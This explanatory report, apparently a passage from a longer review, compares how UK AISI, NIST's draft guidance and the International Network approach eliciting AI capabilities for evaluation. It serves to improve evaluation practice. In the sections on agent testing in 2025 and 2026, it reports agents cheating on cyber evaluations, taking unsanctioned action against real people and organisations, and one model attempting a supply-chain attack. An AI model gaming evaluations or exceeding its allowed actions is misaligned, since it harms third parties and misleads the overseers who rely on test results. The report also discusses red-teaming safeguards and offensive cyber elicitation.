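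These categories can change quickly. It may take an expert to discover a good prompt, but anyone can copy it afterwards. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen made a similar point about tools, which may be used first by experts and later become part of an ordinary chat product. They thought testing with the best available techniques might therefore help predict future performance.

The protocol develops this into a possible forecasting method. If today's model can do a task only with an elaborate scaffold, a later model may manage it with a simple one, so the score with heavy elicitation could preview what future models can do. This would need few resources because the evaluator can use an existing model. UK AISI called the idea promising but did not present a test of its accuracy.

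The *Trends Report* contains some relevant evidence from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. The institute compared the strongest models in a basic scaffold with the strongest models in the best scaffold that outsiders had built. The gap was widest in late 2024, when the better scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. New models in the basic scaffold did not match the previous generation's best agent, so on this benchmark heavy elicitation had shown performance more than one generation ahead of what plain testing would find. That is encouraging for the basic idea, but forecasters can't use it to predict when the plain models will catch up.

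The most recent results in the comparison showed signs that the two lines were converging. One possible explanation is that scaffolds now add less, in which case heavy elicitation will also reveal less about future capabilities. The AI Security Institute could not tell whether this was the cause, because models may have been approaching the top of the benchmark, or developers may not yet have built good scaffolds for the newest models.

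Extending past trends can also underestimate progress. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends. An elicitation experiment on an existing model could give earlier warning of such a jump, but only if the improvement comes from something a scaffold can imitate, such as more careful planning. A scaffold is much less likely to reproduce the effect of new training data or a larger model.

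### Testing agents in 2025 and 2026

The protocol's requirements are easiest to meet with hundreds of short questions. The institute has since moved towards longer tests of agents, where it has far fewer tasks to divide between tuning and final testing. In 2026, it tested seven models on two purpose-built cyber ranges, simulated environments in which an agent has to carry out a long series of attack steps. If an evaluator tunes a scaffold on one range, only one is left for the final test, and a good result there may be a poor guide to performance on a third. *Our Research Agenda* had anticipated this shortage of data. The institute was developing a statistical model to make better use of sparse data by combining results from related tasks and models, although its estimates depend on how similar those tasks and models are.

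Separate test tasks also don't protect against an agent that cheats on all of them. In July 2026, the institute reported cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. If a new prompt makes an agent cheat more often, as METR suspected a prompt might, scores could rise on both the tuning and evaluation sets. The evaluator would have to read transcripts from both the old and new prompts to discover this.

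Giving agents more tools has also become riskier. The protocol lists internet access as an ordinary way to improve performance. In 2026, during a routine cyber evaluation, the institute discovered that agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It later investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which compromises software or services that other people rely on. In October, the institute described changes it had made to its evaluation security and the work that remained.

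## NIST's draft guidance on misuse risk and on benchmark testing

UK AISI's protocol helps researchers test whether an elicitation technique works. A developer preparing to release a model must also decide how much elicitation is enough and what to conclude if an attacker could do more. NIST briefly answers both questions in AI 800-1, its draft guidance on the misuse of AI models. AI 800-2, which followed a year after the second draft of AI 800-1, covers benchmark testing for many purposes, including helping organisations choose which model to buy.

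### What AI 800-1 asks developers to do

AI 800-1 sets seven objectives for managing misuse, starting with identifying the risks before training and ending with disclosure. Under each objective NIST suggests practices, and for each practice it lists recommendations and the documents that could show what a developer did. Most of the guidance on elicitation is in Practice 4.1, which covers capability tests.

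In the January 2025 draft, NIST tells developers to "maximize" a model's performance on the test tasks through methods such as adjusting prompts, scaffolding or fine-tuning. If an attacker could apply more resources than the evaluators did, developers should "account for that gap when interpreting evaluation results". Both are direct instructions, but many other recommendations begin with the weaker "consider", including the suggestions to start with cheap automated tests and to test the model without its safeguards.

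NIST acknowledges that even its direct instructions may not suit every case. Organisations can meet the objectives in whatever way they think is appropriate and proportionate to the risk.

The wording on elicitation changed considerably from NIST's first draft of July 2024:

| Subject | July 2024 draft | January 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | Test systems that are "reasonably optimized" for the task | "Maximize" performance on the task |
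| Methods | Assume an attacker has the weights and can add tools | Adjust prompts, scaffolding or fine-tuning, or use "other means" |
| Attacker's extra effort | "Explicitly account for the uncertainty" it introduces | "Account for that gap" when interpreting results |
| Safeguards | "Consider" giving testers additional access | Also "consider" testing the model without safeguards |
| Record of the method | Enough detail to reproduce the test | The same, with prompts and model settings among the examples |

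"Maximize" is much stronger than "reasonably optimized", but like METR's "full potential capability", it doesn't define when a developer has done enough. Practice 4.1 has no test like METR's of whether another team could quickly do better, and it sets no minimum time, token budget or number of attempts. A developer who spent an afternoon on prompts and one who spent three months on fine-tuning could both report that they had maximized performance.

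The list of methods is also ambiguous. NIST joins them with "or", so a developer might treat fine-tuning as one option among several. On a stricter reading, a developer has not maximised the score if they skip a method likely to raise it.

### Accounting for a better-resourced attacker

The recommendation to account for the gap matters more in practice, because few evaluators can try everything an attacker might. It also lets developers of different sizes use the guidance, since a small company that cannot match a government's hackers can still run an honest test, state how much effort it made and treat the result with caution. The same recommendation covers threats from both a lone criminal and a foreign intelligence service, so NIST does not have to write a separate elicitation procedure for each.

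Before training, developers start by drawing up threat profiles, which set out who might misuse the model, the steps needed to cause harm and where the model could help. For chemical and biological weapons, NIST suggests three examples of attackers outside government: an organised violent group with some funding, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. Developers can compare these attackers' skills, time, access to materials and "elicitation capabilities", which include building tools, stealing weights, fine-tuning on private data and getting around safeguards.

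Suppose a developer is worried about a criminal group with one good programmer, $50,000 and six months. The developer's evaluators have $10,000 and two weeks. Their agent completes 18% of the hacking tasks after two days, 26% after one week and 30% after two. The developer should not assume that the group would also stop at 30%. The developer could extend the work, assume a higher figure or restrict access to the model, but Practice 4.1 does not provide a method for choosing among these options or for estimating how much the extra months would raise the score.

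In both drafts, NIST suggests that developers "consider" a margin of safety when deciding whether to release a model, partly because attackers may learn to improve the model afterwards. The margin should be larger for risks that are more severe or less certain. Like METR, NIST does not give a figure for the margin.

The January 2025 draft adds a useful check on the tests by recommending that developers compare their measurements with what happened when people used similar models in the real world. If a developer's tests had put an earlier model's success rate at 10%, but users were soon managing 40% on comparable tasks, the developer would have good reason to distrust its elicitation for the new model. The check works less well for a new kind of capability, since earlier models will have no real-world record of it.

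### How elicitation affects marginal risk

NIST's second draft also puts more emphasis on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people could already do with other models and tools. This makes it important to elicit the capabilities of the older model used for comparison too.

For example, a new model might complete 50% of a set of hacking tasks in a carefully tuned scaffold, while an older model that anyone can download completes 20% with a bare prompt. The new model seems to add 30 percentage points, but if the older model would reach 42% in the same scaffold, the real difference is 8 points. A developer that puts all its effort into its new model will therefore tend to overestimate the marginal risk, and will tend to underestimate that risk if it tunes the older model more carefully.

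NIST recommends considering the alternatives already available to attackers, but Practice 4.1 does not tell evaluators to prepare the baseline model and the tested model similarly. UK AISI's advice to take the same care over the baseline would fill that gap.

### Testing safeguards

A model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still be capable of helping. Practice 4.1 covers what the model can do, and Practice 4.2 covers whether people could get past its safeguards. To test the safeguards, NIST recommends a red team, a group that tries to misuse the model as an attacker would.

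NIST's draft guidance on misuse risk recommends that developers compare the red team's expertise, resources and time with an attacker's. If the red team has less, developers can compensate by giving it more access or breaking a complicated task into parts. The team should have at least as much information as an attacker would. Developers should also find the lowest level of access at which the team succeeds, from an ordinary online connection to possession of the model's weights.

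NIST relaxed some of this guidance while strengthening the wording on elicitation. In the July 2024 draft, to justify a claim that misuse was unlikely, a developer had to "verify" that an adequately resourced red team could not carry it out. By January 2025, the developer only had to "evaluate whether" such a team could do so. Developers were also supposed to "rely on" independent outside experts in the first draft, but in the second, independence became one of several factors in choosing a team.

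The second draft adds a suggestion to test the model without safeguards. The suggestion matters for capability tests too, because refusals lower a model's score. NIST put it under Practice 4.2, so an evaluator who reads only the advice on measuring capabilities could miss it.

### The appendix on measurement tasks

In January 2025, NIST added Appendix C, a table of ways to measure misuse risk. The table begins with the test setting. A model may only answer questions, or it may have tools, control a computer, work with people or give instructions for a physical experiment. NIST notes that adding tools may give "a better indication of system performance under realistic conditions". Its examples include a Python interpreter and space to reason step by step for mathematics questions, and specialist software for biology questions.

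The table then covers how to grade the answers and how independently the model works. An agent might attack a computer system alone, or a person might carry out the attack with the model's help. If the task can't be neatly divided between the person and the model, NIST considers an uplift study, which tests the two together, the only directly meaningful measure. Uplift studies complicate elicitation because the result depends partly on how well the participants use the model. If they are poor at prompting, more work on the scaffold may not help much.

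Finally, the appendix describes how closely a test should resemble the harmful task. Evaluators might use a safe substitute, such as having novices make a harmless biological agent with properties similar to a dangerous one. They might test only the hardest step, or choose a much easier task, on the reasoning that a model unable to spot a security flaw in a short piece of code is unlikely to find one in a large program.

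This reasoning depends heavily on elicitation. Suppose a model finds the flaw in 12% of short programs with a bare prompt, and its developer concludes that harder tests are unnecessary. With a tool that runs the programs, the model might have found the flaw in 60%. The developer would then have missed the warning at the cheapest stage of testing, where it is also most likely to limit its elicitation effort. NIST intends developers to use the appendix with Practice 4.1, so the instruction to maximise performance presumably covers easy tests as well. But the table has no heading for elicitation effort, and NIST does not warn developers about this mistake.

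### What the commenters wanted

On 8 September 2024, METR responded to the first draft, suggesting fuller guidance on elicitation and stronger model safeguards. NIST's second draft partly followed this advice by adding a single sentence to Practice 4.1 that named prompts, scaffolding and fine-tuning. This guidance was much less detailed than METR's own procedure.

A month later, METR commented on a proposed rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, that would require companies to report on their largest models and computing clusters. METR's *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) suggested that companies use AI 800-1 as the basis for the test results they reported. This would have given NIST's voluntary guidance a role in compulsory reporting.

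METR also listed details the bureau could request. For a test of machine learning skills, these included the agent's scaffold, the time it had and the number of attempts. For uplift studies, they included the participants' experience and whether developers had trained the model not to refuse harmful requests. METR objected to the bureau's proposed wording about measures to "improve performance" on safety tests, because a higher score is a bad sign on a test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon.

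Stanford HAI's *Stanford Response to US AISI RFC* (2024) had the clearest influence on the second draft. The Stanford researchers thought NIST's request for enough detail to reproduce a test was too vague, and cited an index in which only three of fourteen major developers had run reproducible tests for intentional harm. They suggested that NIST ask for specifics such as data collection, preprocessing, prompts, inference parameters (settings like temperature) and evaluator models (models that grade the answers). NIST added these five examples in the same order and almost the same words.

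The researchers also wanted NIST to consider attackers without the weights or extra tools, since improving a prompt requires neither. They cited a study in which changing a prompt's formatting shifted accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. The second draft lists prompts first among the methods for improving performance and no longer ties the recommendation to access to the weights.

NIST did not adopt everything Stanford proposed. Stanford wanted evaluators to treat a test score as a lower bound on the model's capabilities. In Practice 4.1, NIST advises developers to allow for an attacker's greater resources, but does not call the score a lower bound. Stanford also wanted developers to publicly report any overlap between the training data and the test questions. NIST kept its advice to measure the overlap, but did not add a report of it to the documents listed under Practice 4.1.

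The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a Berkeley nonprofit, was more pessimistic. It thought that testing and elicitation were often too uncertain to guide decisions, and that this uncertainty might make it inappropriate to release powerful models widely. It pointed out that NIST had described how a cheap benchmark can suggest a danger that more realistic testing does not confirm, but not the opposite error, in which an easy test with poor elicitation misses a real capability. For example, a model that failed to exploit one type of software flaw might exploit another, especially if an attacker gave it the relevant documentation.

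In the second draft, NIST described its methods as "nascent" and told developers to allow for the immaturity of some measurements. It also suggested that they compare past risk predictions with what similar models had done, which resembles MIRI's proposal to keep a record of capability predictions. But its list of key challenges still gave only the example of a false alarm, although a false reassurance is more dangerous if it leads a developer to publish a model's weights.

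Princeton CITP (2024), a technology policy centre at Princeton University, focused on agents. It argued that a program that finds and exploits software flaws by itself poses a very different risk from a chatbot that writes about hacking. It warned that task-specific improvements, or more computation at run time, might add as much offensive capability as a new generation of model. It suggested considering alternatives to delaying a new model, such as helping likely targets defend themselves, if an older model in a good scaffold could already do the same damage.

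The second draft reflects several of these concerns. It covers marginal risk more fully, and Appendix C includes agents that work without human help. Its list of factors that can improve performance now refers to the computation used to "build or run" a model, where the first draft said only "build." However, NIST received comments from more than 70 experts, so any particular change may not have been due to Princeton's comments. The AI Alliance, another commenter, reported that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations.

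SIIA, a software industry association, asked NIST to label practices as "aspirational" where technical guidance did not yet exist. NIST did not add such labels, but it acknowledged in a footnote that some objectives might be difficult to achieve fully given the state of the science, and that its recommendations might then mainly help organisations move towards them.

### AI 800-2 and benchmark testing

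The Center for AI Standards and Innovation wrote AI 800-2 for a broader range of tests. According to NIST, automated benchmarks may be especially useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money, although they cannot be used to answer every question about a model. Business managers and procurement specialists, among others, rely on the results, and they may not be interested in the most a determined attacker could achieve.

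The first part of the draft covers defining the purpose of a test and choosing benchmarks, the second covers setting up and running the test, and the third covers analysing and reporting the results. The order matters for elicitation because an evaluator needs to know what the result is for before deciding how much to improve a model's performance.

AI 800-2 uses the term "performance optimization" for elicitation. Its design principles are comparability, external validity (whether the result holds outside the test) and cost control. An evaluator may have to trade one off against another.

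Suppose a software company wants a model to fix bugs and tests two candidates on 100 tasks. With the same simple scaffold, model A fixes 42 bugs and model B fixes 45. After the company's engineers spend two days tuning a scaffold for each model, A fixes 58 and B fixes 50. Each comparison is fair in one sense, since the first gives the models identical scaffolds and the second gives them equal preparation, but the two rank the models differently.

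External validity helps the company decide which comparison to use. On these figures, B is better if its programmers will use the model in the simple scaffold, and A is better if an engineer will tune a scaffold before anyone uses it. Either way, the company also needs to check that the 100 bugs resemble those in its own software.

Cost limits how much testing the engineers can do. Five attempts at each of 100 tasks, with 2 million tokens per attempt, use a billion tokens per model, which costs $5,000 at $5 per million tokens. Ten times as many tokens would cost $50,000 per model, which might be more than choosing the better model is worth to the company. A developer checking whether a model could help attack a power station would have good reason to spend that much.

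The main advantage of AI 800-2 is this flexibility, which suits organisations with different questions. Following the instruction in AI 800-1 to maximise performance would often waste a buyer's money and produce a score that the buyer's staff could never match. The disadvantage of this flexibility is that a result obtained with little effort can be appropriate for a buyer but mislead someone who uses it to judge whether the model is dangerous. Readers therefore need to know the test's purpose and how much optimisation the evaluator did.

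In its comments on AI 800-2, Princeton argued that evaluators should make reliability an objective in addition to accuracy. An agent that succeeds in 60% of its attempts might always solve the same 60 tasks out of 100, or it might have a 60% chance of solving each one. A company could give the first kind of agent only the tasks it can do, but would have to check all of the second kind's work. An attacker who can recognise success might prefer the second kind, since it would solve almost every task within a few attempts. A scaffold that raises the average score could produce either kind of agent.

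### The status of the drafts in December 2026

NIST appears to have finalised neither document by December 2026. AI 800-1 looks dormant. Comments on its second draft closed on 15 March 2025, and no third draft or final version seems to have followed. A year later, NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) page still listed it as a second public draft, with the expired comment deadline. The listing is weak evidence by itself, because NIST had not updated the page since January 2025.

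AI 800-1 was partly a response to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025, five days after NIST released the second draft. NIST had also cited an act of Congress as a basis for the work, so the revocation did not necessarily end it. In November 2026, NIST opened for comment separate draft guidance on uplift studies, one of the subjects in Appendix C.

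AI 800-2 is more active, although it is still a first draft. Comments closed on 31 March 2026, and NIST did not plan to publish them, so outsiders may find it hard to tell why NIST made any changes in a later version. NAAIMES (2026), the International Network's best-practice document, already refers readers to the draft and to METR's example protocol for more detail on testing agents, including how to design scaffolds and configure sandboxes, the isolated computer systems in which agents work during a test.

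## The International Network's common practices for third-party evaluators

In July 2026, the International Network published guidance for third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test models for governments and businesses. It builds on NIST's AI 800-2 and gives more specific advice on elicitation, including how to divide test items between tuning and final measurement. The Network also defines elicitation more broadly than UK AISI did in its protocol, because its definition doesn't require evaluators to seek the highest score a model can reach.

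### How the members reached agreement

The Network's members worked out the main principles in December 2025, at workshops held alongside the NeurIPS machine learning conference in San Diego. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed what they had agreed. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, describe the elicitation they did for each test, and check the quality of their results even when money is short. The members did not agree on how flexible report templates should be, and left open what evaluators should prioritise in elicitation.

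The UK led the effort to turn these principles into detailed guidance. According to UK AISI, this guidance was the Network's first best-practice document, and its completion coincided with a meeting in Seoul. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, explains that Australia contributed through its own AI Safety Institute.

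The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science started with automated tests because new third-party evaluators will probably run these first. Once set up, an automated test can score thousands of answers from many models in the same way. Using an existing test also saves the work of writing and checking questions. Free testing software such as Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot comes with many public benchmarks.

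However, evaluators who want automatic scoring may end up measuring whatever a machine can score easily. Public questions may have been in a model's training data, and the best models may all score too highly on an old benchmark for it to distinguish them. The Network therefore wants evaluators to choose automatic grading deliberately and to compare a sample of the grades with human judgements.

### Elicitation to the relevant level

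The Network's definition of elicitation resembles UK AISI's, but the aim is to measure a model's abilities "at a level relevant to the evaluation objective". In February, the members had used the word only for best-case performance, as opposed to performance in expected real-world use, but by July it covered both.

The broader definition makes sense because a poor set-up can distort a measurement of ordinary use too. Suppose a shop wants a model to sort customer emails into eight categories. If the model answers in a sentence when the scoring program accepts only a single word, it will score close to zero. The evaluator has to fix the prompt to learn anything about the model, but has no reason to spend a month looking for the best possible prompt.

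The definition also affects how evaluators compare models. The Network wants every model scored with the same criteria and graders. Prompts and settings can differ between models if the purpose is to find out what each model can do, since a prompt that works badly with one model reveals little about that model's abilities. The prompts and settings should stay the same if the purpose is to test the prompt itself.

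"Relevant" leaves a lot to the evaluator's judgement. The shop can look at how its staff will use the model, but someone testing for misuse has to decide how much an attacker could do, and the Network gives no procedure for that.

### Prompts, settings and records

Evaluators can improve prompts by hand or have a language model propose and test new versions. For each version, the Network asks them to record the change, the reason for it, and the scores before and after. An entry might read: "Asked for the letter only, because the scorer could not read 9 of 72 answers. Score rose from 51% to 60%." Evaluators should also record the versions they rejected and why they chose the final one, so that others can judge whether the test was fair.

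Evaluators should also justify the settings they use to generate a model's answers, namely temperature, top_p and top_k. The last two limit the words a model can choose from at each step. Evaluators should run each item several times, because a model's answers can vary even when the temperature is set to zero. For example, a company serving the model may process many customers' requests together, which can slightly change the output.

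Increasing reasoning effort, the amount of reasoning a model does before it answers, generally raises both the score and the cost. The benefit depends on the subject and can be especially large in advanced mathematics. The Network asks evaluators to choose a setting that suits the objective and to report it next to the result.

Evaluators should also say how they combined repeated attempts. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of answering each question correctly on any attempt, and the evaluator runs five independent attempts per question. The average score will be about 20%. If a question counts as passed when at least one attempt is correct, the score will be about 67%, but if a pass requires at least three correct attempts, it will be about 6%.

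Evaluators should name the provider, the company whose computers ran the model. The same model can have materially different capabilities on different providers, because a provider may limit how much text the model can take in at once, or use quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory.

Evaluators should say whether the model's safeguards were on or off, and why. If they tried to get around the safeguards, they should describe the methods and their effects. The Network acknowledges that there is no robust way to avoid unintended refusals, so evaluators have to look for them in the logs.

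Keeping these records takes little time compared with the testing, and it is probably the most useful part of the guidance. If a Kenyan evaluator and a Canadian one get different scores for the same model, they may find from their records that one used a higher reasoning effort or a provider with a shorter text limit. Without the records, they might have to repeat both tests to find out why.

### The three-way split and its price

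The Network calls tuning on the items used for the final score "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation. To avoid it, evaluators should divide the items into three sets with no overlap:

| Set | Suggested size | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | 2 to 5 items | Experimenting by hand and reading the answers |
| Tuning | 70 to 80% of items | Comparing prompts and settings |
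| Evaluation | 20 to 30% of items | The final score, after tuning has finished |

The disadvantage is that most of the items no longer contribute to the final score. The standard error of a measured success rate, its typical error from chance, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the true rate and *n* is the number of items. For example, if a model's true score is 50% and the evaluator measures it on all 100 items of a benchmark, the standard error is 5 percentage points. If the evaluator instead uses 3 items for exploration, 72 for tuning and 25 for evaluation, the standard error is 10 points. A 95% confidence interval around a score of 50% would then run from about 30% to 70%, compared with about 40% to 60% for the full benchmark.

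Statistical uncertainty makes it much harder to compare models. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. A model that answers 87 correctly may be no better. If a model answers 21 of 25 questions correctly, a similar calculation gives a wider interval, from about 65% to 94%.

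Repeated attempts can recover some of the lost precision. If the model has an even chance on every item, ten attempts at each of the 25 items cut the standard error from 10 points to about 3. But if it always solves half the items and always fails the rest, further attempts don't reduce the standard error, because the uncertainty comes entirely from which 25 items were in the set. Most benchmarks will fall between these extremes.

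On a small benchmark, splitting the items between tuning and scoring can even make the typical error larger. In the earlier planning-prompt example, the best version scored 41% on the tuning challenges and 37% on new ones, a gap of 4 points. Suppose an evaluator tunes and scores on the same 100 items, and this makes the score 4 points too high on average. With a standard error of 5 points, the typical error is about 6.4 points (√(5² + 4²)). Scoring on 25 separate items removes the bias, but the typical error is 10 points.

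There are still good reasons to keep the sets apart. An evaluator can report a standard error of 10 points, and readers can allow for it, but nobody would know that the score from combined sets was 4 points too high. That excess would tend to grow as the evaluator tried more prompts, and it would favour whichever model had received the most tuning.

The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and adds in a footnote that the absolute size of the exploratory or tuning set is typically what matters. With 2,000 items, for instance, the suggested split would put about 1,500 into tuning, far more than an evaluator needs to choose among a few prompts, and leave about 500 for evaluation. At a true score of 50%, the standard error would then be 2.2 percentage points. Using only 200 items for tuning would leave almost 1,800 for evaluation and reduce the standard error to 1.2 points.

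The footnote helps less when the benchmark has 100 items. An evaluator who uses 40 for tuning and 57 for evaluation reduces the standard error of the final score to 6.6 points, but will find it harder to tell a good prompt from one that scored well by chance. If the objective needs only a few obvious repairs to the prompt, a small tuning set is probably enough. If it needs extensive tuning, the evaluator should look for a larger benchmark. The Network recommends a power analysis, which calculates how many items a test needs to detect a difference of a given size. Evaluators should do this before they divide the items.

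### Checking for a degraded model

A low score can also result from testing a faulty copy of the model. The Network lists several causes, including heavy quantisation, bugs in the software that runs the model, and mistakes in the chat template, the formatting that marks where each message begins and ends. If the copy has lost some of the model's capabilities, prompt tuning will not reveal them. The risk of a faulty copy is greatest when evaluators run a model on their own computers, but commercial providers can also change a configuration.

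The Network advises evaluators to run the exploratory set, check that the results are broadly consistent with the developer's or other published scores, and investigate any substantial discrepancy. This check will catch a model that produces nonsense, but two to five items are far too few to detect a moderate loss of accuracy. If the developer reports 80% and a faulty copy of the model would score 60%, the faulty copy still has about a one in three chance of getting at least four of five items right. A sound copy has about a one in four chance of getting three or fewer right.

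A better check would be to run the whole tuning set once before any tuning, with the developer's published prompt and settings. On 72 items, the standard error at 80% accuracy is about 5 points, so a loss of 20 points would usually be obvious. The developer may have reached its score through better elicitation, so if the evaluator used a different prompt, a low score could come from either the prompt or the way the model is served.

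### Agents and other tests outside the scope

The guidance does not cover how to build a test or interpret its results. It also excludes tests of agents, safeguards, expert-level professional skill and propensities (how likely a model is to behave in a certain way). It leaves out the new field of open-world evaluations and human uplift studies, for which it refers readers to guidance from RAND, an American research organisation.

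The exclusion of agents matters most for elicitation because METR and UK AISI now do much of their testing on agents. Besides AI 800-2 and METR's example protocol, the Network refers readers to two research papers, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* and *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. These references contain plenty of useful detail but no method that the ten members have agreed on.

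The guidance is also mainly about models, while most people use products built around them. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) addresses part of this gap. It recommends testing a product the way its users would reach it, with the same tools, filters and stored history. For agents, it suggests measuring partial success and checking whether an agent did what it claimed. Testing the product as users reach it suits a company deciding whether to launch a customer-service agent, but someone estimating what an attacker could do with the underlying model might need to remove the filters and build a better scaffold.

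### Evaluators with little money

The Network leaves open which practices an evaluator should prioritize when it lacks the resources for all of them, and whether a version of a test that uses less compute still counts as good practice. For choosing benchmarks on a limited budget, it points to a paper in *Science* on proportionality. That paper is about how evaluations can provide meaningful information about risks without imposing an excessive burden, according to *New paper in Science* (2026) from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

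Elicitation can use most of a small budget. Suppose an evaluator tries eight combinations of prompt and settings on 72 tuning items, with three attempts at each. That takes 1,728 attempts, while the final score on 25 items takes only 75. The evaluator could instead try all eight on 20 items and run only the best two on the other 52, which would take 792 attempts. But the best combination could be dropped if it does badly on the first 20 items by chance.

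France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security suggests starting with the decision that the test will inform and asking which results would change it. UK AISI summarises the advice as starting with light testing to see whether there is a signal worth investigating, and making the limitations clear in the report. The Singapore AI Safety Institute also recommends starting with a small, focused sample.

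Light testing is sensible for a buyer, who loses little by overlooking a good model. It is riskier in an evaluation for dangerous capabilities, because it may miss one that the model has. An evaluator with little money would do better to test fewer subjects and elicit capabilities properly in each, or to report a low score as inconclusive.

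## Whether to estimate a model's upper limit, an attacker's reach or ordinary use

The published documents all ask for some elicitation, but they do not all ask evaluators to measure the same thing:

| | METR guidelines and protocol (2024) | NIST AI 800-1, Practice 4.1 (2025 draft) | UK AISI, summary of its protocol (2025) | International Network (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target quantity | What other people could reach with plausible further work | What a threat actor could reach | The model's upper limit, and also what particular attackers could reach | The level relevant to the test's objective |
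| Effort | Until another team could not quickly and predictably do better; about a month | "Maximize" performance, then allow for an attacker's greater resources | Fix gross failures and exhaust useful prompt techniques | As much as the objective needs |
| Scaffolding | Improve it over repeated rounds | One of the methods named | Guidance on building agent scaffolds | Out of scope |
| Fine-tuning | Expected | One of the methods named | Not among the techniques listed | Silent |
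| Data splits | Tuning set and evaluation set | Silent on tuning sets; keep test data out of the training data | Avoid leakage and watch for differences between tuning and test tasks | Exploratory, tuning and evaluation sets |
| Compute | At least twice the cost of paying a person | Silent on the amount | Listed as a resource that attackers have in different amounts | Balance cost against statistical power; no amount given |
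| Reporting | Outsiders do the elicitation or check the developer's account | Enough detail to reproduce the test | Consistent format, including techniques that failed | Settings tried, settings discarded and reasons for the final choice |

NIST's other draft, AI 800-2, is closest to the last column, since the Network took its three design principles from it.

Many of the differences follow from the first row. METR had in mind a thief who could fine-tune a model's stolen weights, so it expected evaluators to fine-tune too. The Network was writing partly for organisations that test models for businesses, whose staff will rarely change a model's weights.

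Not every difference between the guidelines comes from which quantity they aim to estimate. The Network gives no advice on scaffolds because it left agents for later. Separate tuning and evaluation sets matter whichever quantity the evaluator wants, so their absence from NIST's Practice 4.1 is just a gap.

### Three correct scores for one model

Let *s*(*e*) be a model's success rate on new tasks under a set-up *e*, which includes the prompt, tools, scaffold, any fine-tuning and the compute the model may use. The three targets are then:

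- **Upper limit:** the highest *s*(*e*) over every possible set-up.
- **Attacker's reach:** the highest *s*(*e*) over the set-ups that a particular attacker could find and afford, given their skill, money, time and access.
- **Ordinary use:** the average of *s*(*e*) over the set-ups people really use, weighted by how often they use each one.

As an illustration, take one model and one task, finding a security flaw in the code of an online shop:

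| Set-up | Success rate | Share of ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Code pasted into a chat window | 10% | 70% |
| Coding assistant that can run the code | 30% | 28% |
| Custom scaffold that took a good programmer three weeks | 55% | 2% |
| Fine-tuned model in a specialist scaffold | 80% | 0% |

The score for ordinary use is 16.5% (0.70 × 10 + 0.28 × 30 + 0.02 × 55). A criminal group with one good programmer, but nobody who can fine-tune a model, could reach 55%. The upper limit is at least 80%, and may be higher if an untried set-up works better.

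All of these figures are correct. The shop's owner needs the first figure to know how many flaws the staff will find with the model's help, but it would badly mislead a developer deciding whether to publish the model's weights. The upper limit can never be below the other two, but an attacker's reach can be below ordinary use. For example, a vandal who knows only the chat window gets 10%, which is less than the average user gets.

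The same attempts can also support different answers, depending on how the evaluator summarises them. In July 2026, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten attempts, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, but it completed the whole attack once.

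The average describes a typical attempt, but an attacker who can keep trying will care more about the one success. If the true success rate were one in ten, 22 independent attempts would give about a 90% chance of at least one complete attack (1 − 0.9^22). A single success is weak evidence for that rate, and the simulated network had no defenders who might notice repeated attempts. Still, anyone who read only the average would miss the possibility of a complete attack. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to choose the statistic that fits their objective, for example the mean for typical performance or a worst-case figure for a risk assessment.

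### The upper limit has no natural end point

UK AISI aims to estimate the upper limit because it wants to avoid underestimating dangerous capabilities. This target is convenient because the evaluator doesn't need to know anything about attackers. If a model fails at a task with the best elicitation anyone can manage, it will fail for any attacker, from a vandal to a foreign intelligence agency. The result also stays valid if a new kind of attacker appears.

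An evaluator estimating the upper limit can't tell when to stop. If a program can recognise a correct solution, repeated attempts push the chance of finding one towards 100%, as in the timetable example. Taken literally, the upper limit on such a problem is 100% for any model with any chance of solving it, so it would not distinguish a weak model from a strong one.

Real results show a similar pattern. In a July 2026 review of ways to measure agents, METR cites AlphaCode, a model that writes programs, whose accuracy rose from close to 0% on a first attempt to over 15% with a thousand retries and over 30% with a million.

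Evaluators often estimate the upper limit by adding resources until the score levels off, then reporting that score. METR points out that this figure isn't well defined if the score never levels off. If it does, that shows only that more of the same resources won't help. A different scaffold might raise the score again, so evaluators can show that the upper limit is at least as high as the score, but not that they have reached it. METR's 2024 stopping rule provides an end point, but it replaces the upper limit with a judgement about what other teams could do.

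### An attacker's resources are a guess

An evaluator estimating an attacker's reach can, in principle, stop after trying everything the attacker could try. The result is also directly relevant to the decision, since a developer protecting a model from criminal gangs can tolerate a capability that only a large laboratory could elicit.

Evaluators still have to decide what an attacker could try, which NIST lists among the key challenges in its misuse guidance. They may not be able to match a malicious actor's time, infrastructure or specialist knowledge, and a realistic imitation may be dangerous or unethical. They may also have to consider several attackers for one capability, because a criminal organisation and a state would use automated searches for software flaws in different ways. In its appendix on chemical and biological misuse, NIST notes that government bodies have sensitive information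 about threat actors and past incidents that companies lack. Private evaluators may therefore be largely guessing about the attacker.

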